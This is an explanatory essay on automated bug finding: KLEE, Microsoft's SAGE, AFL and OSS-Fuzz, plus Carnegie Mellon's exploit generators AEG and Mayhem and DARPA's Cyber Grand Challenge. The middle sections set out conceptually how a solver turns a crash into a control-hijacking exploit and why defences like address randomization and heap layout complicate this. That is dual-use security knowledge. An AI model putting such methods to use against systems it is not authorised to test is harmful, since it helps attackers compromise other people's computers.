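KLEE stores each partly explored path as a "state", which holds the contents of memory and the path constraint. At a branch that can go both ways, it copies the state. The copies share any memory that neither has changed, so KLEE can hold many at once. On a set of ordinary command-line programs, the peak number of states averaged about 51,000 per program.

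Solving constraints took up most of the running time, so KLEE avoids calling the solver where it can. If a path constraint contains x < 10 and the program later establishes that x = 5, KLEE drops the weaker condition. It separates unrelated constraints, as EXE did, and has a more sophisticated cache. Suppose the cache holds the solution i = 5, j = 8 for the constraints "i < 10 and j = 8". If the program adds "i ≠ 3", KLEE checks the old solution first and, since it still works, doesn't call the solver. Similarly, if a set of constraints is already known to be unsatisfiable, KLEE can treat any larger set that contains it as unsatisfiable too. Together, separation and the cache cut the average number of queries in a test workload from 13,717 to 699, and the running time from 300 seconds to 20.

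Programs also read files, take command-line arguments and call the operating system. DART uses whatever value such a call returns. KLEE instead has a model of the environment, about 2,500 lines of C covering some 40 system calls, so it can explore many possible results. If a program opens a file whose name is symbolic, for example, KLEE follows one path for each file in a small simulated directory and one where the file does not exist. It can also simulate failed system calls, such as a write to a full disk. Mistakes in the model can produce false alarms, so users rerun each failing input on the real program.

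KLEE also has to choose which state to run next, and it alternates between two rules. Under the first, it starts at the program's first branch and picks a random direction at each fork until it arrives at a state. If a loop has spawned thousands of states, they are together no more likely to be chosen than a single state on the other side of the same fork. The second rule favors states close to code KLEE hasn't reached yet.

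### What KLEE found

Cadar and colleagues ran KLEE for about an hour on each of the 89 programs in GNU Coreutils, a collection of basic Unix commands such as `ls` and `sort`. The tests KLEE generated covered 90.9% of the lines in each program on average, compared with 68.4% for tests that the developers had written over fifteen years. They tested the whole collection so that they could not be accused of picking favorable examples. They also tried random testing on 15 of the programs, but coverage soon leveled off. Running 44% more random tests raised it by only about 1%.

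KLEE found ten bugs in Coreutils that crashed programs, three of which dated back to at least 1992. One was in `pr`, which lays out files for printing. To expand a tab, `pr` calculates how many spaces it needs by taking a remainder, which the programmer assumed couldn't be negative. If the file contains enough backspaces, the position on the line becomes negative, and so does the remainder. The program then writes almost twice as many characters as its buffer can hold. Across 452 programs, including two other collections of Unix tools and an operating system kernel, KLEE found 56 serious bugs.

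KLEE's tests had higher coverage than the developers', but on its own KLEE detects only crashes and violated assertions, while the developers' tests usually check that a program prints the right answer. To look for wrong answers, Cadar and colleagues needed a specification, and a second implementation gave them one with little effort. BusyBox, a software collection for small devices, reimplements many Coreutils commands. The researchers ran 67 pairs of corresponding commands on the same symbolic input and had KLEE search for any difference in output. BusyBox's `comm`, which compares files, treated two different files as identical, and its `tee` could go into an infinite loop. Most of the other differences they listed were missing features.

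The same comparison can also prove that two programs are equivalent. If KLEE finds no difference on a path, the programs agree on every input that follows it, so if it checks every path and finds no difference, they agree on all inputs. Cadar and colleagues demonstrated this on two ways of computing a remainder, one of which has a shortcut for powers of two. KLEE had only two paths to compare, and it proved that the results match for all nonzero divisors.

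They called that example contrived and said that covering every path is intractable in general, though feasible for many isolated algorithms up to some input size. KLEE routinely proved facts about single paths but rarely about whole programs. Some of the hour-long Coreutils runs ended early, but when time ran out, about 30% of the states KLEE had created were still unfinished. Even a run that covered every path would have given only a bounded proof, because the inputs were normally limited to three short arguments and two eight-byte files.

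### Checking the results

Wang, Zhang and Tanofsky (2015), in *How is Dynamic Symbolic Execution Different from Manual Testing?*, repeated the comparison with the developers' tests on 40 Coreutils programs. They also planted 100 small faults in each program and counted how many each set of tests detected.

| Average per program | KLEE's tests | Developers' tests |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | 80.5% | 70.9% |
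| Planted faults detected | 51% | 54% |

KLEE's tests again covered more code than the developers' tests, but they caught slightly fewer faults, even though there were about ten times as many of them. When Wang and colleagues cut KLEE's tests to the same number as the developers', coverage hardly changed but detection fell to 43%. In `basename`, which can strip an ending such as ".txt" from a file name, KLEE's tests executed every statement without ever stripping an ending successfully. Reaching each line is much easier than following each path, and a fault may show up only on a path that the tests never take. KLEE was better at provoking errors and trying rarely used options, but worse at building input with a complicated structure. The two sets of tests detected 66% of the faults between them, so they work best together. The faults were planted, however, and the small gap in detection may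 not carry over to real ones.

Users also had trouble reproducing some of the 2008 bugs, and in August 2010 one of them wrote to KLEE's mailing list about it. Dunbar answered that the version used for the paper predated the public release and that the team had no good tests to check that KLEE still found the same bugs. Cristian Cadar (2010) added that the current version missed the bugs in `mkdir` and `mkfifo`, which a version from the previous year had apparently still found. Another group later told Cadar (2013) that most of the programs worked but six failed with one of the recommended options. *OSDI'08 Coreutils Experiments*, the KLEE developers' page of notes, warns that changes to KLEE and to the software it depends on have considerably altered its behavior on these programs.

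This is a reason to be cautious about the coverage figures, which depend on one version of the tool and its search rules, but it casts little doubt on the bugs. KLEE produced a command line that triggers each bug, and anyone with the old programs can still run those commands without KLEE. The Coreutils developers confirmed and fixed the bugs within two days, except for one they had already fixed.

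KLEE's developers have kept working on it. The release notes for KLEE 3.1 (2024) list fixes to how it interacts with external code, the problem that had stalled static tools decades earlier. Other verifiers also use KLEE as a component. Symbiotic, the top bug finder in the 2026 SV-COMP rankings, has long used a modified version of KLEE as its symbolic executor.

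## What did Microsoft's SAGE find, and how?

The early symbolic executors mostly worked on programs of a few thousand lines. SAGE, short for "Scalable, Automated, Guided Execution", applied the method to programs the size of Excel, which has millions of lines. Its targets were file parsers, the code that reads a picture, song or document so the computer can show or play it. Windows supports more than 360 file formats. A common mistake in parsers is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. An attacker who can cause one with a malformed picture may be able to take over the computer of anyone who opens it. The Microsoft researchers estimated that each such bug in a released product could cost millions of dollars, because the company had to patch more than a billion PCs.

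The usual way to look for such bugs was blackbox fuzzing, which takes a valid file, changes some bytes at random and checks whether the program crashes. Microsoft required its product teams to fuzz any code that handled untrusted data. Blackbox fuzzing takes little effort and has found thousands of security bugs, but it rarely gets past a branch that needs one particular value. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) proposed "whitebox fuzzing", which also starts from a valid file but uses a solver to decide which bytes to change.

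### The loop

SAGE repeats five steps:

1. Run and check: SAGE runs the program on a file while a second tool, AppVerifier, watches for memory errors. If the program fails, SAGE saves the file.
2. Measure coverage: SAGE records the run as a trace of machine instructions and notes which parts of the program it reached.
3. Collect constraints: SAGE replays the trace with the file's bytes as unknowns and records the path constraint.
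4. Solve: SAGE negates each condition in the path constraint in turn, joins it to the conditions that came before it, and sends the result to Z3, an SMT solver from Microsoft Research. Every solution becomes a new file.
5. Rank: SAGE runs all the new files and scores each by how much code it reaches that no earlier file did. The file with the highest score goes back to step 3.

SAGE reads x86 machine code, the instructions that the processor executes, without needing the source. This makes step 3 harder. Suppose a program subtracts one from byte 5 of the file and jumps elsewhere if the result is zero. In source code that is a single condition. On an x86 processor, the subtraction sets a flag and a later instruction tests it, so SAGE has to keep track of the flag's meaning, "byte 5 minus 1 equals 0", until a jump uses it. But reading machine code lets SAGE test all of Microsoft's products,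 which came from many languages and build systems and included some components that arrived without source code. It also catches errors that the compiler introduced.

### Generational search

Godefroid and colleagues explained how SAGE picks new inputs with a program that reads four bytes:

```
count = 0
if input[0] == 'b':  count = count + 1
if input[1] == 'a':  count = count + 1
if input[2] == 'd':  count = count + 1
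if input[3] == '!':  count = count + 1
if count >= 3:  crash
```

Start with the input "good". None of its letters match, so the path constraint says that the first byte is not "b", the second not "a", the third not "d" and the fourth not "!". SAGE negates these conditions one at a time, and the solver returns "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!". Each of these can have children of its own, but SAGE only negates conditions that come after the one it changed to create the parent. "Gaod" therefore leads to "gadd" and "gao!" but not to "baod", which SAGE has already derived from "bood". This way it generates each of the 16 paths exactly once:

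```
generation 0:   good
generation 1:   bood  gaod  godd  goo!
generation 2:   baod  bodd  boo!  gadd  gao!  god!
generation 3:   badd  bao!  bod!  gad!                (crash)
generation 4:   bad!                                  (crash)
```

A random four-byte input has about one chance in 4.2 million of causing the crash. (Godefroid and colleagues put it at roughly one in a billion, because they counted five failing inputs. There are five failing paths, but 1,021 inputs follow them, since three correct letters are enough and the remaining byte can be anything.)

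A depth-first search negates only the last condition on each path, so it gets at most one new test from each symbolic execution. This hardly matters on the toy program, but on one media player's parser, a single symbolic execution took 25 minutes on average, whereas running a test took seconds. In about ten hours, the depth-first search produced 18 tests and no crashes. Starting with the same file, generational search used six symbolic executions to produce 1,253 tests, 15 of which crashed the parser.

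Generational search also handles wrong predictions better than depth-first search does. SAGE replaced many hard operations with observed values, as DART did, and could not interpret some x86 instructions. In several runs that Godefroid and colleagues checked, more than 60% of the new files did not follow the path SAGE had predicted. A depth-first search can get stuck in a loop when this happens, and one such search stopped after 18 minutes. In generational search, a file that strays from its predicted path and reaches no new code gets a score of zero and moves to the end of the queue, while the search continues with the other files generated from the same parent.

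By the time of the 2008 paper, SAGE had found more than 30 new bugs in large applications Microsoft had already shipped. Two were in a compressed-file parser that testers had fuzzed extensively, and the product team fixed both within a week. In more systematic trials on two media parsers, most bugs were shallow. For one parser, searches that began from valid files reached generations five to seven but found all their distinct crashes within the first four. Reaching more code did not reliably lead to more crashes, which surprised the researchers because SAGE ranks its files by how much new code they reach.

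### The animated cursor bug

In April 2007 Microsoft released an emergency patch for a bug in the Windows code that reads ANI files, which hold animated cursors. Alex Sotirov, an outside security researcher, had reported the bug the previous December, and attackers were exploiting it by the time the patch came out. Microsoft's extensive blackbox fuzzing had missed it.

The bug remained because an earlier fix was incomplete. An ANI file contains a header record, labeled "anih", that includes its own length. The parser originally used that length without checking it, and the fix added a check only for the first such record. A file with a harmless first header and an oversized second one could still corrupt memory. Microsoft's testers had started only from files with one header, and random changes to those files never produced a valid second one.

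SAGE started from an arbitrary ANI file with one header. After 7 hours and 36 minutes on a single processor core, and 7,706 tests, it produced a file that crashed the parser. SAGE had changed the label of a later record from "LIST" to "anih". It had no prior information about the format. It got "anih" from the path constraint, which included the parser's comparison of labels with that word.

This test used a known bug, so SAGE did not discover it. The test is still good evidence that the method can find a serious bug that blackbox fuzzing missed. A grammar describing the file format could also have generated files with two headers, as Godefroid and colleagues acknowledged, but someone would have had to write a grammar for each format.

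### SAGE in production

*Billions and Billions of Constraints*, by Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, describes Microsoft's daily runs of SAGE, which used about 200 machines on average. An earlier version of the paper reports over 400 machine-years of computing between 2007 and 2012, and the final version reports over 500 by 2013. Most of the data came from SAGAN, a logging service that received reports from every SAGE run and recorded more than 3.4 billion constraints from June 2010.

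SAGE's best-known result is that it found roughly a third of all the bugs that file fuzzing uncovered during the development of Windows 7. SAGE usually ran last, so the other tools had already missed these bugs. In a 2011 lecture, Godefroid argued that the true share was closer to half, because the testing lab had used SAGE on only about two thirds of the applications. That adjustment assumes that SAGE would have been equally effective on the remaining third. Because SAGE usually ran last, the result shows that it added something to what Microsoft was already doing, but not how many of the same bugs a blackbox fuzzer would have found with the extra machine time.

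The absolute number of bugs is confidential. Godefroid spoke only of "100s", and Bounimova and colleagues removed the scale from their chart of new crashes per day. They also noted that their figures came from production runs, not controlled experiments. Product groups chose which programs to test, for how long and with what settings, and SAGE's developers had to win these groups over by finding bugs.

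The solver was rarely the bottleneck. In a sample of about 300 applications and 130 million constraints, 90% of symbolic execution tasks averaged 0.1 seconds or less of solving time per constraint. One reason is that SAGE, like EXE and KLEE, leaves unrelated conditions out of each query, which often removes more than 90% of the path constraint.

Most of the solver's answers were proofs that SAGE had no use for. One symbolic execution of a large Office application, reading a 47-kilobyte file, covered about 1.5 billion instructions and gave these results:

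| | |
|---|---|
| Constraints sent to the solver | 25,958 |
| Satisfiable, each giving a new test | 2,980 |
| Unsatisfiable | 22,978 |
| Time spent generating constraints | 2,745 seconds |
| Time spent solving them | 953 seconds |

An unsatisfiable constraint gives SAGE no test. For example, a parser might reject pictures more than 1,000 pixels wide and later check whether the width exceeds 5,000. On a path that has passed the first check, negating the outcome of the second requires a picture that is at most 1,000 pixels wide and also more than 5,000. No such file exists, so SAGE has nothing to run. The problem gets worse further along the path, because each negated condition must be consistent with all the conditions before it.

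Bounimova and colleagues noticed that the slowest tasks consisted mostly of unsatisfiable constraints, so they capped the time SAGE could spend generating constraints in each task and the number it could generate. In the next round of testing, SAGE completed 5.3 times as many symbolic executions per run. A verifier couldn't have saved time this way, because it has to cover every path.

Some of SAGE's other shortcuts can make it miss bugs, as its developers knew. It limits how often it negates conditions from the same branch. It also discards a condition if a later one from the same branch implies it. Suppose a loop counts down to zero from a byte whose value is 200. The path constraint then requires the byte to be greater than 1, greater than 2, and so on up to 199, and at most 200. SAGE keeps only the last two conditions, so it no longer tries to leave the loop after each possible number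 of rounds. Discarding conditions this way reduced the number of constraints tenfold for one media parser, and without it SAGE ran out of memory.

### From search to proof

The production data also showed how much work SAGE was repeating. In one session on about 200 applications, it negated conditions 290,430 times, but at only 3,360 different branches, because Windows programs share so much code. One remedy is to analyze a function once and reuse the result as a summary. Take a function that returns 1 if a number is positive and 0 otherwise:

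```
(x > 0  and  result = 1)   or   (x ≤ 0  and  result = 0)
```

A program that calls this function on 100 numbers, and fails if exactly three are positive, has 2^100 paths through those calls. With the summary, a tool can describe all of them in one formula. The formula contains 100 copies of the line above and the condition that the results add up to 3. The tool then needs at most four tests, two for the branches of the function and two for the final check. But the formula is larger and has more alternatives, which makes the method more like bounded model checking.

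In *Proving Memory Safety of the ANI Windows Image Parser*, Christakis and Godefroid (2015) returned to the cursor parser to prove, using summaries, that it had no buffer overflows left. They switched off the shortcuts that could hide bugs and had SAGE report anything that would invalidate a proof, such as an instruction it could not interpret, a solver timeout or a run that left its predicted path. Wherever the program used an address that depended on the file, SAGE added the condition that the address lay inside the right block of memory, and the solver searched for input that would violate it.

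The researchers concentrated on the parser's 47 top-level functions. To their surprise, running every path was enough for 34 of them, taking less than 12 hours per function. It was also enough for one more after they fixed the number of iterations in two loops. For the last 12, they chose five functions to summarize by hand. This worked because the parser's main components return little to their callers except whether they succeeded, so the summaries stayed simple.

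The proof holds only under several assumptions:

- The file is no longer than 110 bytes, and each icon in it contains one image. The ANI file from which SAGE had found the 2007 bug gave it 10,072 symbolic bytes.
- The tools themselves are sound.
- The property is "attacker memory safety", which covers only memory accesses that the contents of the file can influence. The parser could still crash for other reasons or draw the wrong cursor.
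- Certain known violations are fixed or ignored.

Christakis and Godefroid needed the last assumption because the parser was not memory safe. It reserved memory using the image sizes declared in the file, without checking them, so a file that understated them caused buffer overflows. Microsoft fixed these in a later version of Windows, though the researchers believed they would be hard to exploit. The parser also had some harmless overflows, and some code that deliberately reads past the end of its memory and catches the resulting error.

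So the attempt at a proof uncovered bugs in a parser that Microsoft had fuzzed for years with SAGE and other tools. In the 2011 lecture, Godefroid had suggested that if nobody can find bugs in a program, it is "observationally equivalent" to a verified one. The ANI parser is an awkward case for that view, because it might well have seemed bug-free to anyone who relied on fuzzing.

The work took three months. Verifying Microsoft's Hyper-V took more than ten people several years, but Hyper-V is a much larger program, and its verifiers aimed to prove that it behaved correctly in general. The ANI parser is one of the smallest image parsers in Windows, yet raising the limit from 100 to 110 bytes increased the number of paths from 1,297 to 8,081 and the running time from just over an hour to about seven hours.

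Godefroid's lecture ended with a half-joking timeline that put blackbox fuzzing at 2000, whitebox fuzzing at 2005 and "Verification" at 2015. *Fuzzing* (Godefroid, 2020) still listed affordable exhaustive testing of large applications as an open problem.

### What became of SAGE

According to Godefroid, SAGE had run for more than 1,000 machine-years and processed around 10 billion constraints by 2020. By then, Microsoft had also begun to offer the technology to customers through a cloud service called Project Springfield, which its developers thought of as a "million-dollar bug detector". Customers uploaded their software, and the service ran several fuzzers on it in parallel. Microsoft renamed the service Microsoft Security Risk Detection in 2017.

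The service closed on June 25, 2020. Microsoft Research's notice, *Microsoft Security Risk Detection*, attributed the decision to a change in who does the testing. Professional testers used to audit a program before release, but developers now increasingly run automated tests as they write it. They compile the program with "sanitizers", built-in checks for memory errors, and fuzz it continuously. That September, Microsoft (2020) announced the replacement, OneFuzz, an open-source framework that developers could run themselves.

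Microsoft developed OneFuzz in the open only until 2023, when its team decided to archive the open-source project. The team said it was too small to maintain the project while also serving the rest of the company, where OneFuzz had become a significant internal platform. The code is still public, and anyone can copy and modify it, but it last changed on November 1, 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

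## Can a solver construct an exploit as well as a crash?

SAGE produced files that crashed programs, and someone then had to work out how much each crash mattered. Many crashes are of no further use to an attacker. An exploit is an input that lets the attacker do more than cause a crash, typically by taking control of what the program runs next. People still wrote nearly all exploits by hand in 2011, when Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University showed in *AEG* that a solver could write some of them. They called the task automatic exploit generation.

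The principle is to add one more condition to the query that a symbolic executor already sends to its solver:

```
     path(x)       (input x follows this path through the program)
and  bug(x)        (on this path, the program breaks a safety rule)
and  control(x)    (x determines what the program runs next)
```

The last line narrows the solutions from inputs that trigger the bug to exploits. That line can be satisfiable because a running program keeps its data in the same memory as its record of where to continue, so a write that runs past the end of the data may change that record.

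Avgerinos and colleagues described exploit generation as verifying that a program is exploitable, whereas traditional verification shows that a program is safe. Both use the same engine, but in exploit generation part of the specification describes a successful attack.

Whether the last line holds depends on details that source code leaves out. Copying 12 bytes into a 10-byte buffer is an error in C, but a compiler may round the buffer up to 16 bytes, in which case the extra bytes do no damage. AEG therefore searched for bugs in the source code, where the search is easier, and ran the compiled program on each failing input to get its memory layout. It added this layout to the formula and tested the solver's answer on the real program.

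### From AEG to Mayhem

AEG's symbolic executor was KLEE with about 5,000 lines of code added. Unmodified KLEE found only one of the bugs that AEG exploited, partly because it explored inputs too short to overflow anything. AEG first estimated how long an input had to be and skipped shorter ones. Skipping them misses no exploits if every exploit meets the length condition, but AEG also allowed narrower conditions that could miss some.

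AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, in just under two minutes on average. The researchers had picked the programs, which included a wireless setup tool, a file compressor and two mail servers, from public lists of vulnerabilities. Two of the exploits used bugs that nobody had reported, though Avgerinos and colleagues conceded that attacks of that type were mostly "not terribly exciting". Ten exploits needed no human help. For the other six, the user had to supply part of the input, such as the "@" in an email address.

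The group's next system, Mayhem, came out in 2012 and needed only the executable file. It generated exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and 7 on Windows, and again two of the bugs were previously unknown. For ten of the programs, the researchers gave Mayhem an input that already caused a crash. Like AEG, it handled only two old and well-understood kinds of bug.

The group's overview article, *Automatic Exploit Generation*, describes a small test of whether Mayhem could tell dangerous crashes from harmless ones. The researchers ran a crude fuzzing script on 1,168 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. In 13 minutes it caused 756 crashes, which they traced to 52 distinct bugs. They checked the bugs by hand and found five that an attacker could use to take control. Mayhem wrote exploits for four of the five, the slowest in 28 seconds. It missed the fifth because one redundant constraint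 overwhelmed the solver. Once the researchers removed that constraint, Mayhem needed less than five seconds.

Mayhem's developers called it "sound but incomplete", which reverses a sound verifier's guarantee. When Mayhem declared a bug exploitable, it was always right, because it had already built the exploit. But its failure to find an exploit didn't prove that none existed.

### 1,200 bug reports

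In June 2013 the Mayhem team announced that it had run the tool on about 23,000 Debian programs and found thousands of crashes, and that it was about to file some 1,200 bug reports. Kurt Seifried of Red Hat, who expected to assign official vulnerability numbers to them, forwarded the news to a security mailing list (Seifried 2013, *1.2k bug reports for Debian, some may be security*). He asked for a description, a fix and the outcome of an attack for each one, saying he would otherwise be overwhelmed.

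Alexandre Rebert of the Mayhem team confirmed in a reply on the same list that most of the bugs had no security implications (Rebert 2013). Mayhem had generated only "a couple of exploits" from the crashes. Rebert thought each program's maintainers were best placed to judge the rest, and admitted that this was an unsatisfying answer. In a related project, the team checked the programs in Debian's main directory and found more than 13,000 bugs. It had shown just over 150 of them, about 1%, to be exploitable.

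The essay *Symbolic execution in vuln research* called most of Mayhem's bugs "remarkably trivial" and said they affected obscure software that had no bearing on security. Its author suspected that the tool worked poorly on more valuable targets. The team's own overview article largely supports this. It said tools of this kind could handle programs the size of common Linux utilities, but bugs deep inside Internet Explorer or Adobe Reader were typically out of reach.

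The essay also argued that symbolic execution hardly appeared in public records of vulnerabilities. This absence is weaker evidence against SAGE, because Microsoft fixed many of the bugs SAGE found before releasing the software and kept the numbers confidential. The criticism applies more to Mayhem's bug count than to its exploits. A developer with 52 crashes to fix gains a lot from learning which four to fix first, even if the other 48 are trivial.

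### The Cyber Grand Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted machines that could find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers used them. Its Cyber Grand Challenge began in 2014 with 104 teams, and seven reached the final in August 2016. For more than eight hours, their machines attacked one another's programs and patched their own without human help. ForAllSecure, a Carnegie Mellon spin-off, won the $2 million prize with a new version of Mayhem (DARPA, 2016).

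The organizers wrote the programs for the contest and planted bugs in them. The programs ran on a simplified operating system with seven system calls, compared with more than 300 in Linux, so the teams didn't have to model a realistic environment. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018) describes two ways a machine could prove a vulnerability. It could crash a rival's program and leave previously agreed values in the processor, which showed that it controlled what would run next, or it could extract four bytes from a secret area of memory.

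*Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), which describes the machine that came third, reports that almost every team used symbolic execution. The machine, also called Mechanical Phish, searched mostly with AFL, a fuzzer that mutates inputs at high speed and keeps those that reach new code. A symbolic executor helped with branches that AFL could not pass. *Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues) reports that this combination crashed 77 of 128 test programs, compared with 68 for AFL alone. Mechanical Phish then replayed each crash symbolically, added the conditions for one of several standard attacks and used the solver to search for an input that met them. It exploited 15 of the 82 programs in the final, and the next best machine exploited 11.

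The contest had 96 rounds. In each round, a machine received a score for every program in play:

```
score = availability × security × evaluation
```

- Availability ran from 0 to 1, depending on how well the machine's version of the program still worked and how fast it ran.
- Security was 2 if no rival had successfully attacked that version, and 1 otherwise.
- Evaluation was 1 plus the fraction of the six rivals that the machine had successfully attacked.

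Installing a patch took the program offline for a round, and it scored zero for that round. Suppose a machine has no attack of its own on a program. If a rival is attacking that program, leaving it unpatched earns 1 point a round, while a perfect patch earns 0 in the first round and 2 in each round after that. The patch breaks even after two rounds and comes out ahead from the third. If nobody can attack the program, the patch loses 2 points. Rivals attacked only 20 of the 82 programs, so patching was usually a waste.

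As a result, Mayhem won even though it stopped working properly partway through and did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds. The University of Virginia, one of the institutions behind the runner-up, reports on its *Cyber Grand Challenge* page that Mayhem ranked first for availability but sixth for both attack and defense. Mechanical Phish, the best attacker, had patched programs as soon as it could. Its developers later calculated that it would have won if it had patched only the programs it had exploited itself.

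The blogger fuzyll (2016) re-scored the final from DARPA's data in *the only winning move* and found that a machine that did nothing would have come third with 258,500 points, ahead of Mechanical Phish with 254,452. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues also placed the idle machine third, with a slightly lower score. Both estimates may be too high. As fuzyll pointed out, some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched the program, and those would have worked on a machine that never patched anything.

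In the qualifying round, the organizers tested patches against their own attacks on the planted bugs. They dropped this test for the final, so a program counted as secure if no rival could break it. 62 programs went unbroken, even though the organizers had planted a vulnerability in every one. Like the ANI parser, this result is evidence against Godefroid's idea that a program is as good as verified if nobody can find bugs in it.

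Mayhem then entered a contest against human hackers and finished last. Mechanical Phish did better when it assisted a human team in the same contest. It used the humans' interactions with each program as starting points for its own search, and produced more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found.

### Why one formula is not enough

AEG and Mayhem did not attempt to bypass two defenses that were already common. Data execution prevention stops a program from running instructions in writable memory, so an attacker cannot simply supply new code as input. Address space layout randomization puts parts of the program at different memory addresses on each run, so an attacker does not know which address to target.

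Address randomization is hard for a solver to handle. If the formula treats the address as another unknown, the solver can choose one that suits its input, and the resulting exploit works only on the rare run when the program is loaded at that address. The attacker needs an input that works wherever the program is loaded, or must first get the program to reveal an address and then build the rest of the attack around it. Another tool from Carnegie Mellon could adapt some exploits to get past both defenses, but it relied on code that Windows and Linux still left at fixed addresses in 2013.

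The heap, the region of memory from which a program requests blocks as it runs, is a further obstacle. An overflow can damage whatever lies next to the overflowing block, which depends on the blocks the program has requested and released. Changing a few bytes of a crashing input usually won't change that layout.

Sean Heelan built an early exploit generator in 2009 by adding an attack condition to the formula for a crash. In *PhD Thesis*, he later called this approach conceptually flawed and found the same flaw in every system he knew of, including all the Cyber Grand Challenge entrants. Their design assumed that one step could turn a crashing input into an exploit, whereas a human expert usually discards most of that input and writes something closer to a multi-stage program. Mechanical Phish's developers had run into the same problem. Their machine could not go back and prepare memory before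 triggering a bug, so it depended on the fuzzer to find a crash where memory was already in the right state.

Heelan divided exploit construction into stages and used fuzzing-style search for each. A person could fill in any stage the software couldn't solve. His system first assumed a convenient heap layout and checked whether an exploit was possible from there. It started the slow search for a way to produce that layout only if the check succeeded. He tested the system on ten vulnerabilities in the PHP and Python interpreters. He expected solvers to keep a limited but important role where precise reasoning was necessary.

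Work on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities has since moved toward language-model agents. DARPA (2025) said entrants to its AI Cyber Challenge built on large language models to find and patch flaws in open-source software. In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly used agents that read code, guess where a flaw is, test the guess with tools such as fuzzers and debuggers, and try again. An agent can plan an attack in several stages, which was not possible with a single formula for one path. Running the target program still shows whether the attack works.

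### Dual use

A defender and an attacker can send a solver the same formula for a program path. Any solution is an input the attacker can use as an exploit, and if the formula is unsatisfiable, the defender knows that no input on that path gives an attacker control. The Carnegie Mellon team presented its tools as a way to decide which bugs to fix first, but also noted that exploits had become "a new type of ammunition" for governments and that better verification would probably mean better exploit generation.

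Like bug finders generally, the attacker has the easier task because one satisfiable query is enough. The defender has to rule out every way of taking control on every path, including ways that nobody has yet written down as a formula. One solution is to leave out the attack condition and prove that no input triggers the bug, which also rules out every exploit that depends on it. Christakis and Godefroid did this when they checked the cursor parser for memory safety. However, harmless bugs also make the proof fail, and the parser had several.

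Even a patch can help an attacker. Avgerinos and colleagues describe earlier work in which David Brumley and others compared a program with its patched version. If the patch adds a safety check, a solver can look for an input that fails the check, and that input is likely to trigger the bug on any computer that doesn't have the patch.

Defenders can also use exploits to build filters that block similar inputs. AEG could use the solver to generate more solutions to the same formula, and in an hour it produced between 576 and 3,265 different exploits for each of five programs. Defenders could test a filter against these to check that it blocks more than the first exploit, but attackers could also search them for one that gets through.

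## Why did coverage-guided fuzzing overtake symbolic execution, and what do hybrid fuzzers add?

Mechanical Phish had a solver, but most of its searching was done by AFL (American Fuzzy Lop), a tool written by the security researcher Michal Zalewski. AFL does not reason about the program it tests. *Technical Details*, from the documentation of AFL's successor, AFL++, calls the tool "a collection of hacks" and lists speed, reliability and ease of use as its only governing principles.

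### AFL's loop and its map

AFL keeps a queue of input files, which can start with a single file, and repeats three steps:

1. Change: AFL takes a file from the queue and alters it. It begins methodically, flipping each bit in turn, adding small numbers and inserting values that often cause trouble, such as the largest integer. Later it makes several random changes at once and splices files together.
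2. Run: AFL runs the program on each altered file and records the route through the code.
3. Sort: if the program crashes, AFL saves the file for a human to inspect. If the route contains something new, the file joins the queue. AFL discards the rest.

To record the route, AFL inserts a few instructions at every branch point when it compiles the program:

```
cur_location = (a random number, fixed at compile time)
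map[cur_location xor prev_location] += 1
prev_location = cur_location / 2
```

The "xor" combines the numbers of the current and previous locations, and the result picks out a counter for the step between them, called an edge. The map has 65,536 one-byte counters, so AFL can check it in microseconds. In a program with 10,000 branches, about 7% of edges share a counter with another edge. Without the division by 2, a step from A to B would look like a step from B to A, because A xor B equals B xor A. The code Zalewski posted to AFL's mailing list in *implementation porn for the morbidly curious* (2014) did not yet have the division.

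Recording edges can distinguish runs that visit the same blocks of code in a different order. For example, the routes A-B-C-D-E and A-B-D-C-E visit the same blocks, but the second contains three edges that the first doesn't. AFL also groups the edge counts into ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15 and so on), so it detects when a block runs twice instead of once but ignores a loop that runs 48 times instead of 47.

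AFL avoids path explosion by tracking the edges an input covers instead of the whole path it follows. Thirty independent "if" statements give more than a billion paths but only about a hundred edges. This also means AFL discards an input that follows a new path made entirely of edges it has already covered, even if a bug lies on that path.

AFL's documentation reports an experiment on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to files. Each version of the fuzzer started from a dummy text file, which reached 156 blocks:

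| What the fuzzer kept | Blocks reached | Best input it built |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind changes) | 228 | First 4 bytes of a patch |
| Inputs that reached new blocks | 855 | An almost valid patch |
| Inputs that reached new edges | 1,452 | A patch with one edit |
| Inputs with new edges or counts | 1,765 | A patch with four edits |

### The public record

Zalewski argued against symbolic execution in 2015, in *Symbolic execution in vuln research*. He estimated that fairly simple fuzzers had found around 70% of the remote-code-execution vulnerabilities (bugs that let an attacker run code on someone else's computer) disclosed in the previous few years. He credited almost all the rest to manual work. He gave no count to support the figure, and he was not a neutral judge because he had developed a fuzzer himself.

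His explanations are easier to assess. Outsiders could not test or build on SAGE and Mayhem because their code was secret. Researchers also tended to test their tools on bugs others had already found. After Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, became public, several teams claimed their tools would have caught it. Zalewski thought such claims were prone to bias, and SAGE's rediscovery of the animated cursor bug is open to the same objection. Even if his 70% figure is right, it reflects how many people ran each kind of tool as well as how good the tools were.

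Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source software, in 2016. By May 2025, the date of the latest totals on Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page, it had helped developers find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs in 1,000 projects. It runs three coverage-guided fuzzers (AFL++, libFuzzer and Honggfuzz) and no symbolic executor. Google's computing power accounts for some of these results, so the totals don't measure which method finds more bugs per hour. But they complicate the idea that verification engines are useful because they search for bugs. Symbolic executors have found far more bugs than whole-program proofs have, but fuzzers, which cannot prove that a program has no bugs, have a longer public list of finds than either.

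### When cheap tests win

*A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) explains how a simple testing method could outperform a more sophisticated one. It divides a program's inputs into k groups. Within each group, either every input triggers the same bug or none triggers any, so testing one input shows whether the whole group triggers a bug. The tester's confidence, x, is the fraction of all inputs that belong to groups already tested.

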